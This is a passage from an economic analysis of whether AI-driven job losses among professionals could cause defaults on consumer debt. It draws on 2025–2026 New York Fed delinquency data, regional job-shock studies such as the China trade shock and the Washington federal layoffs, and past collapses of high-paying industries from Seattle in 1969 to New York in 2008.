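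At the end of September 2026, 10.9% of student loan balances were at least 90 days late or in default, up from 9.4% a year earlier. Over the same year, the rate at which balances became 90 days late fell from 14.26% to 7.72%, according to *New York Fed* (Farrington, 2026), an article on the bank's quarterly report. The first figure covers all balances that were behind at that date, whenever they fell behind, while the second covers only those that fell behind in the previous four quarters.

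| Quarter | Stock: 90 or more days late | Flow: newly 90 days late over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 9.4% | 14.26% |
| Q4 2025 | 9.6% | 16.19% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.3% | 10.86% |
| Q2 2026 | 10.6% | 7.83% |
| Q3 2026 | 10.9% | 7.72% |

The flow into serious delinquency was high in 2025 because servicers did not report missed federal student loan payments to credit bureaus after the pandemic pause until the first quarter of that year, when a backlog arrived all at once. The flow is a four-quarter moving sum, so the backlog stayed in the figure for a year and then dropped out (Quartz, 2026). Differences between successive sums suggest that new serious delinquencies have run at roughly 1.5% to 2% of balances a quarter since mid-2025. The fall from 16% to under 8% is therefore mostly due to the backlog leaving the four-quarter window, and only a small part is due to borrowers doing better.

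About 7% of all balances became seriously late during the year, but the share that was seriously late grew by only 1.5 points. Borrowers with about 5% of balances must therefore have caught up, consolidated their loans or left the data in some other way.

Even the 10.9%, about $180 billion, understates overdue student debt. Government records show 9.8 million people in default, owing $250.4 billion (Farrington, 2026, *Student Loan Defaults Nearly Doubled In A Year*). Part of the gap is probably old debt, because a default usually drops off a credit report after seven years but stays in the government's count. Another 3.5 million people were past due, 1.2 million of them close to default (Farrington, 2026, *1.2 Million Borrowers Are At Risk Of Student Loan Default*).

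Few of these borrowers look like the displaced professionals in Citrini's memo. New York Fed economists studied the 3.6 million people who defaulted on student loans between October 2025 and March 2026. Their credit scores averaged 567, well into the subprime range, before they missed a payment, and they were most common in the South. Of those with a credit card, 56% were behind on one, and 20% of those with a mortgage were behind on it. But delinquent and defaulted student borrowers together held only 1% of mortgage balances and 2% of card balances, so the economists thought fears of contagion were premature.

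The next rise in missed payments and defaults is also likely to have little to do with AI. About 7 million former SAVE borrowers, who had not been required to make payments for two years, had to start choosing new plans in July 2026. The New York Fed's researchers expected the first missed payments to appear in the data around the end of 2026 and defaults in the middle of 2027. Anyone using student loan data to study displaced lawyers will have to separate them from this much larger group.

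### Cards, car loans and home-equity lines

Credit card delinquency is higher in poorer neighbourhoods. *Americans' credit card debt hits a record high* (Bragg, 2026) reports that 10.3% of card balances in the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods became at least 90 days late over the past year, compared with 4.4% in the richest quarter. The national rate was 6.9%, up from 5.2% before the pandemic.

The neighbourhood figures come from *A Look at the Wider Divide in Credit Card Delinquency by Income* (2026), in which the New York Fed economists Lee, Mangrum and colleagues sorted borrowers by neighbourhood income and cards by year of issue. They found that delinquency had risen above its pre-pandemic level in all four income groups, most steeply in the poorest. One reason was easier lending during the pandemic, when the share of new credit limits going to the poorest quarter rose by nearly two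 percentage points and the median credit score of people receiving new cards fell from 699 to 688 (EconoTimes, *New York Fed links wider credit card distress gap to pandemic lending*, 2026). Relief programmes were raising everyone's scores at the time, so lenders had probably relaxed their standards by more than the 11-point fall implies. Lee and colleagues thought that prices, interest rates and the end of pandemic support mattered more, and expected new delinquencies to keep improving if there were no further economic shocks.

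Displacement of professionals would raise the 4.4% figure, narrow the gap between rich and poor areas, and lead to missed payments on older cards whose owners had never missed one. The gap has instead been widening since 2022.

The share of credit card balances at least 90 days late is a misleading measure of current distress. It rose from 7.6% in 2022 to 12.8% in early 2026, a level last seen in the Great Recession. Liberty Street Economics' *How Distressed Are Consumers?* (2026) attributes the rise to lenders reporting old, written-off debts for longer, while new delinquencies had been steady for almost two years.

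The comparison of loan types below uses the New York Fed's figures for mid-2026. The dollar amounts are approximate and come from applying the 2026 rates to September balances.

| Loan | Newly 90 days late, year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | Roughly, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 1.29% | 1.52% | $200 billion |
| Student loans | 12.88% | 7.83% | $130 billion |
| Credit cards | 6.93% | 6.97% | $90 billion |
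| Car loans | 2.93% | 3.00% | $50 billion |
| Home-equity lines | 1.15% | 1.15% | $6 billion |

Repayment of credit cards and car loans barely changed, while repayment of mortgages worsened. The payment order, meaning which debts borrowers keep paying longest, would predict the opposite if prosperous homeowners were running out of money. The weakness is mostly in FHA and VA loans. McBride (2026), in *MBA*, reported that the foreclosure rate on FHA loans had reached 1.89%, the highest since early 2017.

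Home-equity lines are the debt to watch among professionals, because usually only owners with equity and good credit can get them. Only 0.56% of this debt was becoming seriously delinquent at the end of 2024, according to New York Fed figures. If a displaced owner is living on a home-equity line, it will look healthy until the credit runs out, because each new draw can cover the last month's payment.

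### How lenders cut credit lines

Unlike the balance on most loans, the balance on a card or credit line can grow before the borrower defaults. Someone laid off with an $8,000 balance and a $30,000 limit may well owe the full $30,000 by the time she stops paying. Banks call this amount the exposure at default. If the bank recovers a tenth of it, the loss is $27,000, whereas a calculation based on her balance on the day of the layoff would put the loss at $7,200. Cutting the limit early is the cheapest way to reduce the exposure.

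A card issuer can lower a limit at almost any time, without waiting for a missed payment. Issuers regularly check their customers' credit reports, which don't show layoffs but do show rising balances on other banks' cards. They can also cut a customer's limit because of how similar customers behave. In 2008 American Express cut the limit of Kevin Johnson, an Atlanta businessman who paid on time, from $10,800 to $3,800, and told him that other people who used their cards where he had shopped had poor repayment records. An issuer worried about software engineers could similarly cut limits based on employer or postcode. Across the country, card limits fell by roughly a quarter between 2008 and 2010.

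A cut to one credit limit can lead to others. A borrower who owes $12,000 on cards with limits totaling $40,000 is using 30% of her credit. If one bank cancels a $20,000 card that she has never used, that share rises to 60%. Her credit score drops, although she has borrowed nothing more, and her other banks see the lower score.

Federal rules protect home-equity lines a little better. A bank can freeze a line if it reasonably believes that a change in the borrower's finances will prevent her from repaying, and a layoff could justify that belief. It can also freeze the line if the home's value falls significantly. Regulators count a fall as significant once it equals half of the equity left after the mortgage and the full line. The neighbour with the 3% mortgage has a $900,000 home and owes $533,000. If he had a $100,000 line, he would have $267,000 of equity beyond it, so his bank could freeze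 the line after a fall of $133,500, or about 15%. Many banks froze lines in 2008. An owner who counts on the line as his emergency fund could lose access to it in the same slump in which he loses his job.

There was little sign in 2026 that lenders were cutting professionals' credit. Card limits rose by $115 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Card Limits Climb $115 Billion as Delinquencies Ease* (2026). Banks reported stricter card standards in the Fed's July survey of loan officers, but EMARKETER's *Credit card delinquencies are at levels not seen since the Great Recession* suggests that this has increased competition for affluent customers. Professionals have probably been gaining credit, which lets them borrow for longer after a layoff but exposes banks to larger losses if they default.

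### Could the losses rival those on mortgages?

Mortgage debt is about ten times card debt, but when borrowers default, mortgage lenders usually recover most of their money and card lenders recover very little. Whether mortgage or card losses are larger depends mainly on house prices.

Suppose AI displaces a million households, each with the product manager's mortgage of $600,000 on a $750,000 home and $20,000 on cards. Suppose also that 30% default on the cards, where banks lose 90% of the balance, and 10% default on the mortgage. The card loss is $5.4 billion whatever happens to housing. The mortgage loss, with the same selling costs as before, is:

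| Fall in house prices | Mortgage loss | Card loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5.4 billion |
| 10% | $6 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 20% | $12 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 30% | $18 billion | $5.4 billion |

Mortgage losses and card losses are equal when house prices fall by 9%. The default rates behind this figure are guesses, and few professionals bought as recently as the borrower in this example. With a mix of older mortgages like her neighbour's, prices would have to fall much further before mortgage losses overtook card losses. Lenders would therefore probably lose more on consumer debt in a mild displacement, and more on mortgages in anything like a housing slump.

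In either case, banks would take losses on cards sooner than on mortgages, because they typically write off card debt after 180 days, long before a foreclosure would be complete. Many of the government's losses on student loans would never appear as defaults. If the displaced lawyer moved from the ten-year schedule to a $150 monthly RAP payment, the Treasury would collect about $12,000 a year less from her, but her loan would still count as current.

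## Studies of regional job shocks

When the product manager in the earlier examples loses her job, other people in her city keep theirs, and she can sell her house to someone who still has a salary. In Citrini's scenario, many people in the same few cities lose their pay at once, so buyers and job openings disappear together. Economists study that situation by comparing regions that a shock hit hard with regions that it mostly missed.

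### How the comparisons work

Studies of local shocks start from an event outside the region, such as a new foreign competitor, that hurts some places more than others because of the industries they already had. Researchers then check whether the harder-hit places did worse. Comparing cities with high and low unemployment is not enough to show that job losses cause missed mortgage payments, because the housing market may have caused the job losses, as when a fall in house prices puts builders and estate agents out of work.

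The best-known example is China's export boom, which Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, date to the early 2000s, when the United States gave China permanent normal trade relations and China joined the World Trade Organization. To measure the effects, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties whose residents mostly work within the group. They gave each zone an exposure score:

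exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports)

Import growth here is a percentage of what Americans already bought from each industry. Suppose 10% of a town's workers make furniture and 2% make computers, and Chinese imports grow by 20% of American furniture purchases and 30% of computer purchases. The town's exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.02 × 30 = 2.6 percentage points. A university town with no factories would have an exposure close to zero.

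Imports might have risen because American demand for furniture changed, which could affect furniture towns directly. Autor and colleagues therefore used only the part of import growth predictable from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If those countries were also buying much more Chinese furniture, the cause was probably in China. The study also adjusted for differences between zones in education, age and the overall share of factory jobs.

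They found that each extra point of exposure reduced manufacturing employment by 1.79 jobs per 100 working-age adults between 2001 and 2019, and total employment by 1.74. The table applies these estimates to zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure.

| | Less exposed zone | More exposed zone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (percentage points) | 0.51 | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Manufacturing jobs lost per 100 adults | 0.91 | 2.09 | 1.18 |
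| All jobs lost per 100 adults | 0.89 | 2.04 | 1.15 |

In a zone with 100,000 working-age adults, the gap in manufacturing is about 1,180 jobs. The gap for all jobs is almost as large, so other local employers hired hardly any of the people the factories let go. This finding is less certain than the manufacturing figure, because Census surveys, which count employed people instead of jobs, suggest that other employers made up about a quarter of the loss.

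### Jobs that did not come back

China's share of American imports stopped growing around 2010, but exposed zones still had not recovered by 2019. Income per head had grown about 1.8 percentage points less in the more exposed zone than in the less exposed one. Government transfers rose by far less than the lost income, and most of the increase was in Social Security and Medicare, which people mainly receive after they stop working permanently.

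Zones with many graduates fared better, which is relevant to professionals. By 2019 their employment rates had more than recovered and their loss in income per head had faded, whereas in zones with few graduates total employment fell by more than manufacturing employment did. The better-educated zones recovered largely because people left. Each point of exposure cut their working-age population by about 9%, so the 0.66-point gap in the table would mean roughly 6% fewer working-age residents. This helps the employment rate among those who remain but makes it harder to sell a house.

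A later study, *Places versus People* (2025), used government records to follow individual workers. By 2019, total employment in exposed places had more than recovered, although it was still low relative to their increased populations. The new jobs went mostly to young people and immigrants, often in lower-paid services, while the original factory workers stayed in the area and never fully recovered their earnings. Lenders holding the original workers' mortgages would therefore have gained little from the recovery.

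Autor and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison for the decline of coal mining after 1980 and found that recovery was slow there too, as it was with trade. Employment in coal areas was lower a quarter of a century later, and their working-age population did not fall noticeably until after 2000.

### Debt that rose before it failed

Factory closures in the 2000s led first to more borrowing, rather than straight to missed payments. In *Import Competition and Household Debt*, Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues (2022) linked exposure to Chinese imports with the Equifax credit records that the New York Fed uses for its quarterly debt report.

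The study measured exposure to Chinese imports by shipping costs. Goods that are light for their value are cheap to send across the Pacific, so their American makers faced the most competition. Between 1999 and 2007, China's share of American purchases rose by 6 percentage points in the industries with the lowest shipping costs and by 2 points in those with the highest. Shipping costs depend mostly on a product's weight and value and were unrelated to local house price growth, so they are a reasonable stand-in for an outside shock.

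Barrot and colleagues then compared areas one standard deviation apart in exposure, a typical gap between two areas. From 2000 to 2007, the more exposed area lost about $2,100 of income per person in total, and its debt grew by 2 to 4 percentage points more. Average debt in 1999 was $23,500, so that is about $470 to $950 of extra debt per person, or 22 to 45 cents for every dollar of lost income.

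The averages include many people whose jobs were never at risk. A household survey that recorded each person's industry produced larger estimates, but it covered only about 720 people. Workers in more exposed industries lost around $18,000 over the period and added about $8,500 of debt, while their spending did not measurably fall.

Almost all the extra borrowing was against homes. Home-equity lines grew about 10 percentage points faster in the more exposed area, although that estimate is imprecise, and credit card balances hardly differed. The extra borrowers were mainly people who already had debt. The effect was concentrated where house prices had risen fastest, and home-equity borrowing did not detectably rise in areas with slow price growth.

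Once house prices fell, households could no longer cope by borrowing. Chinese imports kept growing after 2007 and incomes in exposed areas kept suffering, but debt there stopped rising. Between 2007 and 2011, a person living in an area one standard deviation more exposed was about 0.24 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a mortgage, against an average of 11.5%, and about 0.28 points more likely to face foreclosure, against an average of 3.9%. These effects are modest, at about 2% more delinquency and 7% more foreclosure relative to the averages. Both were largest where households had earlier borrowed most.

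Barrot and colleagues found a possible reason why people borrow against jobs that aren't coming back. They used a national survey of older Americans that asked people in work how likely they would be to find an equally good job within a few months if they lost theirs. In less exposed areas the average answer was 47%, and 44% of those who lost work had a job two years later. In exposed areas the average answer was slightly higher, at 49%, but only 34% of those who lost work had a job two years later. The question and the outcome don't match exactly, so the comparison between areas is more informative than the gap between expectations and outcomes within either one. It suggests that people in exposed areas judged their prospects by how the job market used to be.

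The extra borrowing appeared to be greatest among middle-aged people with good credit scores in richer, better-educated neighbourhoods, although the differences between groups were only weakly significant. Displaced professionals such as engineers could easily make the same mistake, and they would be able to borrow more. If they did, their home-equity debt could rise for several years before they missed payments.

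### Missed pay in government shutdowns

Most factory workers in the early 2000s were not professionals. Federal employees are a closer match for indebted professionals, since many have degrees, steady salaries and mortgages. Budget disputes in Congress abruptly stopped their pay twice in the 2010s.

In *How Individuals Respond to a Liquidity Shock* (2020), Michael Gelman and colleagues studied the 16-day US government shutdown of October 2013 using the linked bank and card accounts of people on a personal finance app. Affected workers received one pay cheque about 40% smaller than usual and got the money back within two weeks. Their spending still fell by about 58 cents for each dollar of delayed pay.

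Most of them did not go without, however. Many had little cash when the pay cheque came up short, and they coped by putting off bills, including mortgage payments and credit card balances. A mortgage lender typically charges no late fee for the first 15 days and does not report a missed payment to the credit bureaus until it is 30 days late, so delaying a mortgage payment by two weeks is in effect a free loan. Scott Baker and Constantine Yannelis studied the same shutdown with data from another personal finance website and found that some of the fall in spending came from people at home doing for themselves what they normally paid for.

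The 2018–19 shutdown was a harder test. It lasted 35 days, and about 800,000 federal workers missed two pay cheques in a row, worth about $7,700 before tax to someone on $100,000 a year. But pay stopped in the second week of January and most back pay had arrived by the end of the month, so a worker who had paid the January mortgage instalment usually had the money again by the time the next one was due. Congress also guaranteed the back pay before the shutdown ended, and some credit unions offered interest-free loans to cover the gap.

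The shutdowns show that people with secure, decent salaries can run short of money within two weeks, and that the mortgage is among the bills they postpone. The shutdowns offer little evidence about default, because workers and lenders knew that the missing pay would arrive. They could not know that if AI had taken over the job.

### Washington after the federal job cuts

In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) led layoffs and buyouts that hit the Washington region hardest. Of all recent shocks, this one most resembles a sudden loss of professional work in a single region. Brookings' *After the 'fork'* estimates that the federal government directly employed 9.7% of the region's workers before the cuts, and ranks the region just behind Silicon Valley for the share of residents with a degree.

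The job losses took most of a year to appear in the statistics. More than 150,000 federal employees nationwide accepted an offer to resign but stay on the payroll until 30 September 2025, and official figures counted them as employed until then. Total employment in the Washington region was slightly up in the first half of 2025. By December it had fallen by about 56,000 over the year, or 1.7%, the largest fall of any big American metropolitan area. About 54,000 of those were federal jobs. Severance pay and long notice periods could similarly hide AI layoffs from the statistics.

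Private employers in the Washington region then cut jobs too. In July 2026, *Federal Workforce in Washington Region Hits 30-Year Low Amid Job Losses* (Kiser, 2026) reported that the region had 100,500 fewer jobs than a year earlier, including 54,500 fewer federal jobs. About 46,000 of the losses were outside the federal government, compared with only about 2,000 in calendar 2025. This looks like a local version of the spreading job losses that Citrini describes. Some of the losses were more direct, because the government also cancelled contracts with private firms, and a slump in start-up funding hurt the region too. The figures cannot separate the effect of lost contracts from that of lower spending by laid-off workers.

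Unemployment rose much less than the job losses would suggest. Across the region it rose by 1.3 percentage points in the year to November 2025, about 3.5 times the national increase. In Northern Virginia it rose from 2.2% to 3.3%, which is still low (Arlington Magazine, *Did DOGE Cripple Northern Virginia's Housing Market?*). Arlington, a wealthy Virginia county across the river from the capital, lost jobs as fast as anywhere in the country (McCaffrey 2026, *Arlington employment drops 4.5%, tying with D.C. for nation's biggest decrease*). Yet its unemployment rate in September 2026 was 2.9%, slightly lower than a year earlier (McCaffrey 2026, *Number of jobless Arlington residents still up nearly 25% since Trump's return*).

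Several things can explain the gap. The job figures cover jobs in the county, while the unemployment rate covers its residents, many of whom work elsewhere. Some of those who left federal jobs retired, and others moved away. People who stopped looking for work were also no longer counted as unemployed, even if they still had a mortgage to pay.

The losses were also uneven by race. Black workers hold a larger share of federal jobs than of all jobs, and by late 2025 their unemployment rate in the region had risen more than twice as much as white workers' rate. By August 2026, the Black unemployment rate in the District of Columbia had passed 10%, according to *D.C. Has Nation's Highest Unemployment Rate. For Black Workers, It Tops 10%* (Brown, 2026).

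### More homes for sale, few signs of default

Homes came on to the market almost at once. Active listings in the Washington area were 25% higher in April 2025 than a year earlier, the biggest jump on record (Dyos, 2025, *Home listings in Washington, D.C., see biggest jump ever*, *Fortune*). Most of the resignations took effect months later, so some owners were evidently listing their homes because they expected to lose their jobs.

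*Mixed Signals*, a Richmond Fed update (Pessin and Tringali, 2026), compares the Washington area's housing market in March 2026 with March 2024. Listings rose by nearly 50%, against 27% nationally, while sales rose by only 7%. Homes took an average of 50 days to sell, up from 35, and 19% of sellers had cut their asking price, up from 16%. The area lost about 24,000 residents to net migration in the year to July 2025, after a small gain the year before.

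Prices mostly held, however. The median sale price across the metropolitan area was 12% higher than two years earlier, though a median can rise without any home gaining value if fewer cheap flats are sold. Talking Points Memo reported from local market data that the median within the District was more than 6% lower in February 2026 than a year before. By June, Brookings' *A housing market on the precipice* (2026) described falling rents and softening home prices across the region. The District's fall is well within the 14% that the product manager could absorb and still repay her loan by selling.

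Mortgage trouble has been hard to find. McBride's comparison showed that serious delinquency did not stand out in any state in the third quarter of 2026, but state averages could easily hide a problem in the Washington suburbs. If half of the 54,000 people who lost federal jobs in 2025 had mortgages, and a tenth of those fell at least two payments behind, the rate household surveys found among the unemployed after 2008, there would be 2,700 troubled loans. The region has roughly a million mortgaged homes, so its delinquency rate would rise by only about 0.27 percentage points.

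Some of the damage might also be too recent to appear in the data. The household in the earlier example had $40,000 in savings. If its salary had stopped on 30 September 2025 with no severance, and its spending and benefits were the same, its money would have lasted until about the end of February 2026 for someone living alone, or late June with a working partner. After ninety days of missed payments, the person living alone would appear in the serious delinquency figures by about June, and the couple by October. If many households were in that position, the figures for late 2026 and early 2027 should show it.

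So far, the Washington case supports the early steps from layoffs to lenders' losses, but not the later ones. Professional jobs disappeared, and private employers also cut back. Homeowners responded mainly by selling, which most can do without defaulting unless prices fall much further.

### Where mortgage delinquency is rising

*Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?*, a nationwide analysis published by the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics in February 2026, divides zip codes into four groups by average income and tracks the share of mortgage balances that became at least 90 days late over a year. In the poorest group, this share rose from roughly 0.5% in 2021 to nearly 3% by late 2025, while in the richest group it stayed low. The national average in 2025 was about 1.3%, close to normal for years outside the Great Recession, when it exceeded 8%.

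They then sorted counties into twenty equal groups by how much unemployment had changed in a year. The rate at which mortgages became delinquent rose by almost 0.6 percentage points where unemployment rose most, and by about 0.2 points where unemployment was stable or falling. A similar comparison using house prices found more delinquency where prices had fallen, but the relationship was weaker. The stronger relationship with unemployment fits the bank records showing that most borrowers default because they run out of cash.

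Neither chart is a local-shock study, because the method doesn't isolate an outside cause. The worst-hit counties were concentrated in Florida and Minnesota, and Florida's Gulf Coast also had steep falls in house prices, which may have reduced employment as well as home equity.

The economists sorted places by income in one chart and by unemployment in another, but never by both together. Their results therefore don't show whether rising unemployment in a rich county leads to missed mortgage payments, as it apparently does in a typical one. Prosperous areas may have stayed healthy because their residents have large savings, which would also protect lenders if AI displaced those residents. It could equally be that few of their residents had lost their jobs by the end of 2025, which would offer lenders no such protection. Following delinquency in Washington's richer suburbs through 2027 would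 be one of the better ways to tell which explanation is right.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Professionals have more savings than factory workers and usually more home equity, so the same number of job losses should lead to fewer defaults. They also have larger loans, and the evidence from the 2000s suggests that people with good credit borrow when they lose their income. Professionals who default would therefore probably do so longer after losing their jobs, and would owe more by then.

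Displaced professionals might find it harder to borrow against their homes than furniture workers did in 2004. Adjusted for inflation, American house prices rose by 55% between 2000 and 2007, and lenders competed to refinance people with little income. In late 2026 prices were growing slowly, and only displaced owners who already had a home-equity line could easily borrow this way.

Graduates are more willing to move than other workers, which helped better-educated areas recover from the China shock. Among people born in the United States, though, the movers were mainly aged 25 to 39, and many of today's mortgage borrowers are older. Rate lock also discourages owners with low-rate mortgages from leaving. In Washington, departures appear to have contributed to the extra listings, so moving can protect a household's income while weakening the housing market for neighbours who have to sell.

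Moving also depends on having somewhere better to go. The China shock was concentrated in factory towns of the Southeast and Midwest, and a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure was more than twice as exposed as one at the 25th. AI exposure is much more even. In the Brookings estimates described earlier, the share of workers in exposed jobs was only 12 percentage points higher in San Jose than in Las Vegas, one of the least exposed big cities. A laid-off federal lawyer could look for work in Chicago or Dallas, where the cuts did not affect private law firms, but if AI reduced demand for lawyers everywhere, she would find openings scarce in those cities too.

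This evenness also limits what local-shock studies can detect, because they measure how much worse one place did than another and miss whatever happened to all of them. Suppose AI cut employment by 2% in every city and by a further 1% in San Jose. A comparison between cities would detect the 1% but couldn't distinguish the 2% from a national slowdown, while mortgage losses in San Jose would depend on the full 3%. The comparison could also overstate the harm, because it would miss benefits that reached every city, such as a Federal Reserve interest rate cut in response to the shock or cheaper services that left households with more money.

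Autor and colleagues faced the same difficulty in studying trade. To estimate absolute effects, they had to combine their regional results with a model of the whole economy. They concluded that the country as a whole gained slightly while many regions ended up poorer. If delinquency in 2028 has risen only a little more in San Jose than in Las Vegas, researchers will need a similar model, or national data from before the shock, to know whether lenders were safe in either city.

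## Past collapses of well-paid industries

The differences between areas in the regional studies were often modest. It is rarer and more severe for a city to lose a tenth of its jobs because its best-paying industry shrinks. Five American examples since 1970 stand out. All five have fairly good records of jobs, house prices and lenders. Mortgage defaults are harder to trace, and no source separates defaults by the industry's workers from everyone else's.

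### Seattle after 1969

Boeing was by far the largest employer in Seattle, and commercial aircraft made up about two-thirds of its sales by 1968. Airlines had ordered more jets than they could fill, and they began cancelling orders that year. Military and space work shrank next, and in March 1971 Congress cancelled Boeing's supersonic airliner. Boeing's workforce fell from 148,672 at the start of 1968 to 62,400 three years later, according to the University of Washington's *Document 48*. Aluminium and timber, two of the state's other big export industries, slumped at about the same time (San Francisco Fed, 1973). Seattle-area employers cut 70,000 jobs, 12.5% of the total, between 1969 and 1971, and unemployment reached 13%.

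No house price index covers the city in those years. *Current Housing Market Situation* (1973), a report by the federal housing department (HUD), describes prices as stagnant and sometimes falling in 1970 and 1971. Rents fell more clearly, and in April 1973 they were still 10% to 15% below their 1969 level.

There is no default rate for Seattle either. The closest substitute is the number of homes the Federal Housing Administration owned, since it pays the lender's claim on a failed loan and takes over the house. It owned 327 homes in the area at the end of 1969, about 5,150 in April 1973 and, by HUD's count, 5,600 a year later. Most were worth $15,000 to $20,000 after repairs, which was cheap even then. Few were in the suburbs east of Lake Washington, where many high earners lived.

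The count leaves out mortgages without federal insurance, which better-paid families were more likely to have, so it may miss some of their defaults. But the share of homes east of the lake that were empty and for sale also stayed below the area average. *Seattle's Adaptation to Recession* (Rainey et al., 1973) argues that the city coped mainly because its residents had been well paid, and people who lost their jobs kept spending from their savings.

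Seattle's largest bank, Seattle-First, survived the slump but nearly failed in 1983, when loans it had bought from an Oklahoma bank that lent to oil drillers went bad. House prices recovered well before jobs did. Existing homes sold for about 10% more in April 1974 than a year earlier, while HUD did not expect total employment to be back near its 1969 level until the spring of 1976.

### Houston in the 1980s

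The price of imported oil fell from $36.95 a barrel in April 1981 to $10 in August 1986. Houston lost 212,000 jobs, 13.4% of its total, in the 61 months to April 1987, according to the Dallas Fed's *Economic Continuity and Change* (1992). Nearly half of the city's 115,500 jobs in oil and gas extraction disappeared. The slump had two stages, with a partial recovery in 1984 before the oil price collapsed.

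House prices fell 22% over the worst five years, according to the federal index. They fell more in smaller oil towns, including 40% in Lafayette, Louisiana, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *U.S. Home Prices* (2005). The Dallas Fed's *1982–90* (2003) recounts that by mid-1987 lenders were foreclosing on properties at a rate of 30,000 a year in Harris County, which contains most of Houston and had about a million households. Houston had 200,000 vacant homes, twice the normal number for its size, and agencies pushed prices down further by selling repossessed properties there.

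The Texas case also had the most lender failures. In the 1980s, 425 banks failed in the state, including nine of its ten largest bank holding companies, according to the FDIC's *Banking Problems in the Southwest*. Of the 279 savings and loan associations (specialist mortgage lenders) in Texas at the end of 1987, 225 failed or had to merge. The banks had lent first to drillers and then, as oil weakened, to developers of offices, shops and flats. Home loans to laid-off engineers did not cause most of the failures.

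Houston regained its lost jobs by May 1990, eight years after the peak, but house values had not fully recovered in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Only 6,800 of the 257,000 jobs the city added between 1987 and the end of 1991 were in oil and gas extraction, the industry that had collapsed. Business, health, legal and professional services added about 105,000. AI can now do some of that work, so a city that lost jobs to AI could not count on those services to replace them.

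### Southern California after the Cold War

When the Cold War ended, the Pentagon bought fewer aircraft and missiles. Los Angeles County lost 489,600 jobs between December 1990 and January 1994, or 11.9% of the total, according to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*. Defence manufacturers there cut 77,000 jobs, which was 40% of their workforce but only about a sixth of the county's losses. Shops and wholesalers cut about 152,000. A national recession and a collapse in property construction hit the county at the same time, so defence cuts caused only part of the slump.

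Many laid-off aerospace workers were unemployed for a long time. In the Van Nuys and Burbank area, 41% of those laid off from 1991 onwards were on extended unemployment benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness*.

The median home price in Los Angeles fell 25% in three years, and prices in Beverly Hills and Newport Beach fell 40% to 50%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *California Real Estate Woes*. One owner in the article had bought his home for $425,000 in 1990 with $85,000 down, or 20%, the same share as the product manager. The home was now worth $325,000, less than his original loan of $340,000, and he was still making payments.

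Experts had disagreed about whether this could happen. In October 1990 George Salem and Donald Wang, analysts at the brokerage Prudential-Bache, forecast that prices would fall by 25% or more. Bank of America economists replied that outsiders did not understand the state's property market, and a San Francisco Fed economist argued that scarce, productive land justified the prices. Local forecasters expected defence cuts to have only a modest effect.

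Foreclosures in California rose slowly and peaked in 1996, more than two years after Los Angeles had stopped losing jobs. Lenders repossessed more than 15,000 homes in a single quarter that year. According to the FDIC history's first volume, *An Examination of the Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s*, most of the California banks that failed were new or small ones in the south of the state, which had generally made risky construction and commercial property loans. House prices in Los Angeles returned to their 1990 level around 2000, when the county still had slightly fewer jobs than in 1990.

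### The Bay Area after the dot-com boom

The dot-com bust is the closest precedent for displaced professionals with large mortgages. Investors stopped funding internet companies in 2000, and the firms that sold them equipment and software soon lost customers. The San Jose metropolitan area lost about 200,000 jobs between the end of 2000 and 2003, close to a fifth of its total. San Francisco and its neighbouring counties lost more than a tenth of theirs. Unemployment in San Jose rose from under 2% to about 9%. San Jose's job loss was proportionally the largest of the five cases, and as fast as Seattle's.

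The dot-com bust had little effect on house prices in San Jose. Repeat-sale indexes, which compare prices of the same home at successive sales, fell by less than 10% in 2001. Prices were then roughly flat until 2003 and had reached new highs by 2004. Prices in the most expensive suburbs fell considerably further.

The FDIC's study of home prices found no American city in a housing bust in 2003, but it defined a bust as a fall of at least 15% over five years. For San Jose, that meant comparing 2003 prices with those of 1998, before the steepest part of the boom, so even a large fall from the 2001 peak would not have counted.

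The job losses hurt demand for housing in San Jose. Rents there fell by about 30% between 2001 and 2004. In the two years after San Jose's house prices peaked, prices across California rose by about a fifth, so homes in San Jose became much cheaper relative to the rest of the state.

Default notices in Santa Clara County, the centre of Silicon Valley, rose from a very low level, but no wave of foreclosures followed. By 2005 California lenders were repossessing fewer homes than at any time in more than a decade. There is no public default rate for laid-off technology workers, so the number who came close to foreclosure is unknown.

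Most owners also had a lot of equity. Over three years of the boom, San Jose prices had risen 51% after inflation. Someone who bought a $500,000 home in 1997 with 20% down would have owed less than $400,000 in 2001 on a home worth more than $750,000. If that owner lost her job, she could still sell for close to the peak price. People who bought in early 2001 were much more exposed. Some employees also owed tax, a debt that credit bureaus don't record, because they had exercised stock options in 2000 and kept the shares. The gain they were taxed on had vanished by the time the tax was due.

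The best-known lender to fail was NextBank, the card-issuing arm of the San Francisco company NextCard, which regulators closed in February 2002. It lent over the internet to customers nationwide, so local layoffs don't explain its losses. House prices recovered within about three years, but employment in San Jose did not return to its 2000 level until around 2015.

### New York after 2008

In the New York case, unlike the others, the lenders themselves were the industry that collapsed. Securities firms in New York City cut about 28,000 jobs, roughly 15% of their total, in the two years or so after the financial crisis began. Workers who stayed also took large pay cuts, as Wall Street's cash bonuses fell by almost half in 2008. The city as a whole lost about 4% of its jobs, a smaller share than the country did.

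House prices in the metropolitan area fell by about a quarter, but they had peaked in 2006, before the layoffs, so the national housing bust caused at least part of the fall. Manhattan apartment prices fell by about a fifth and recovered by around 2014. Prices in the wider region did not recover until about 2020.

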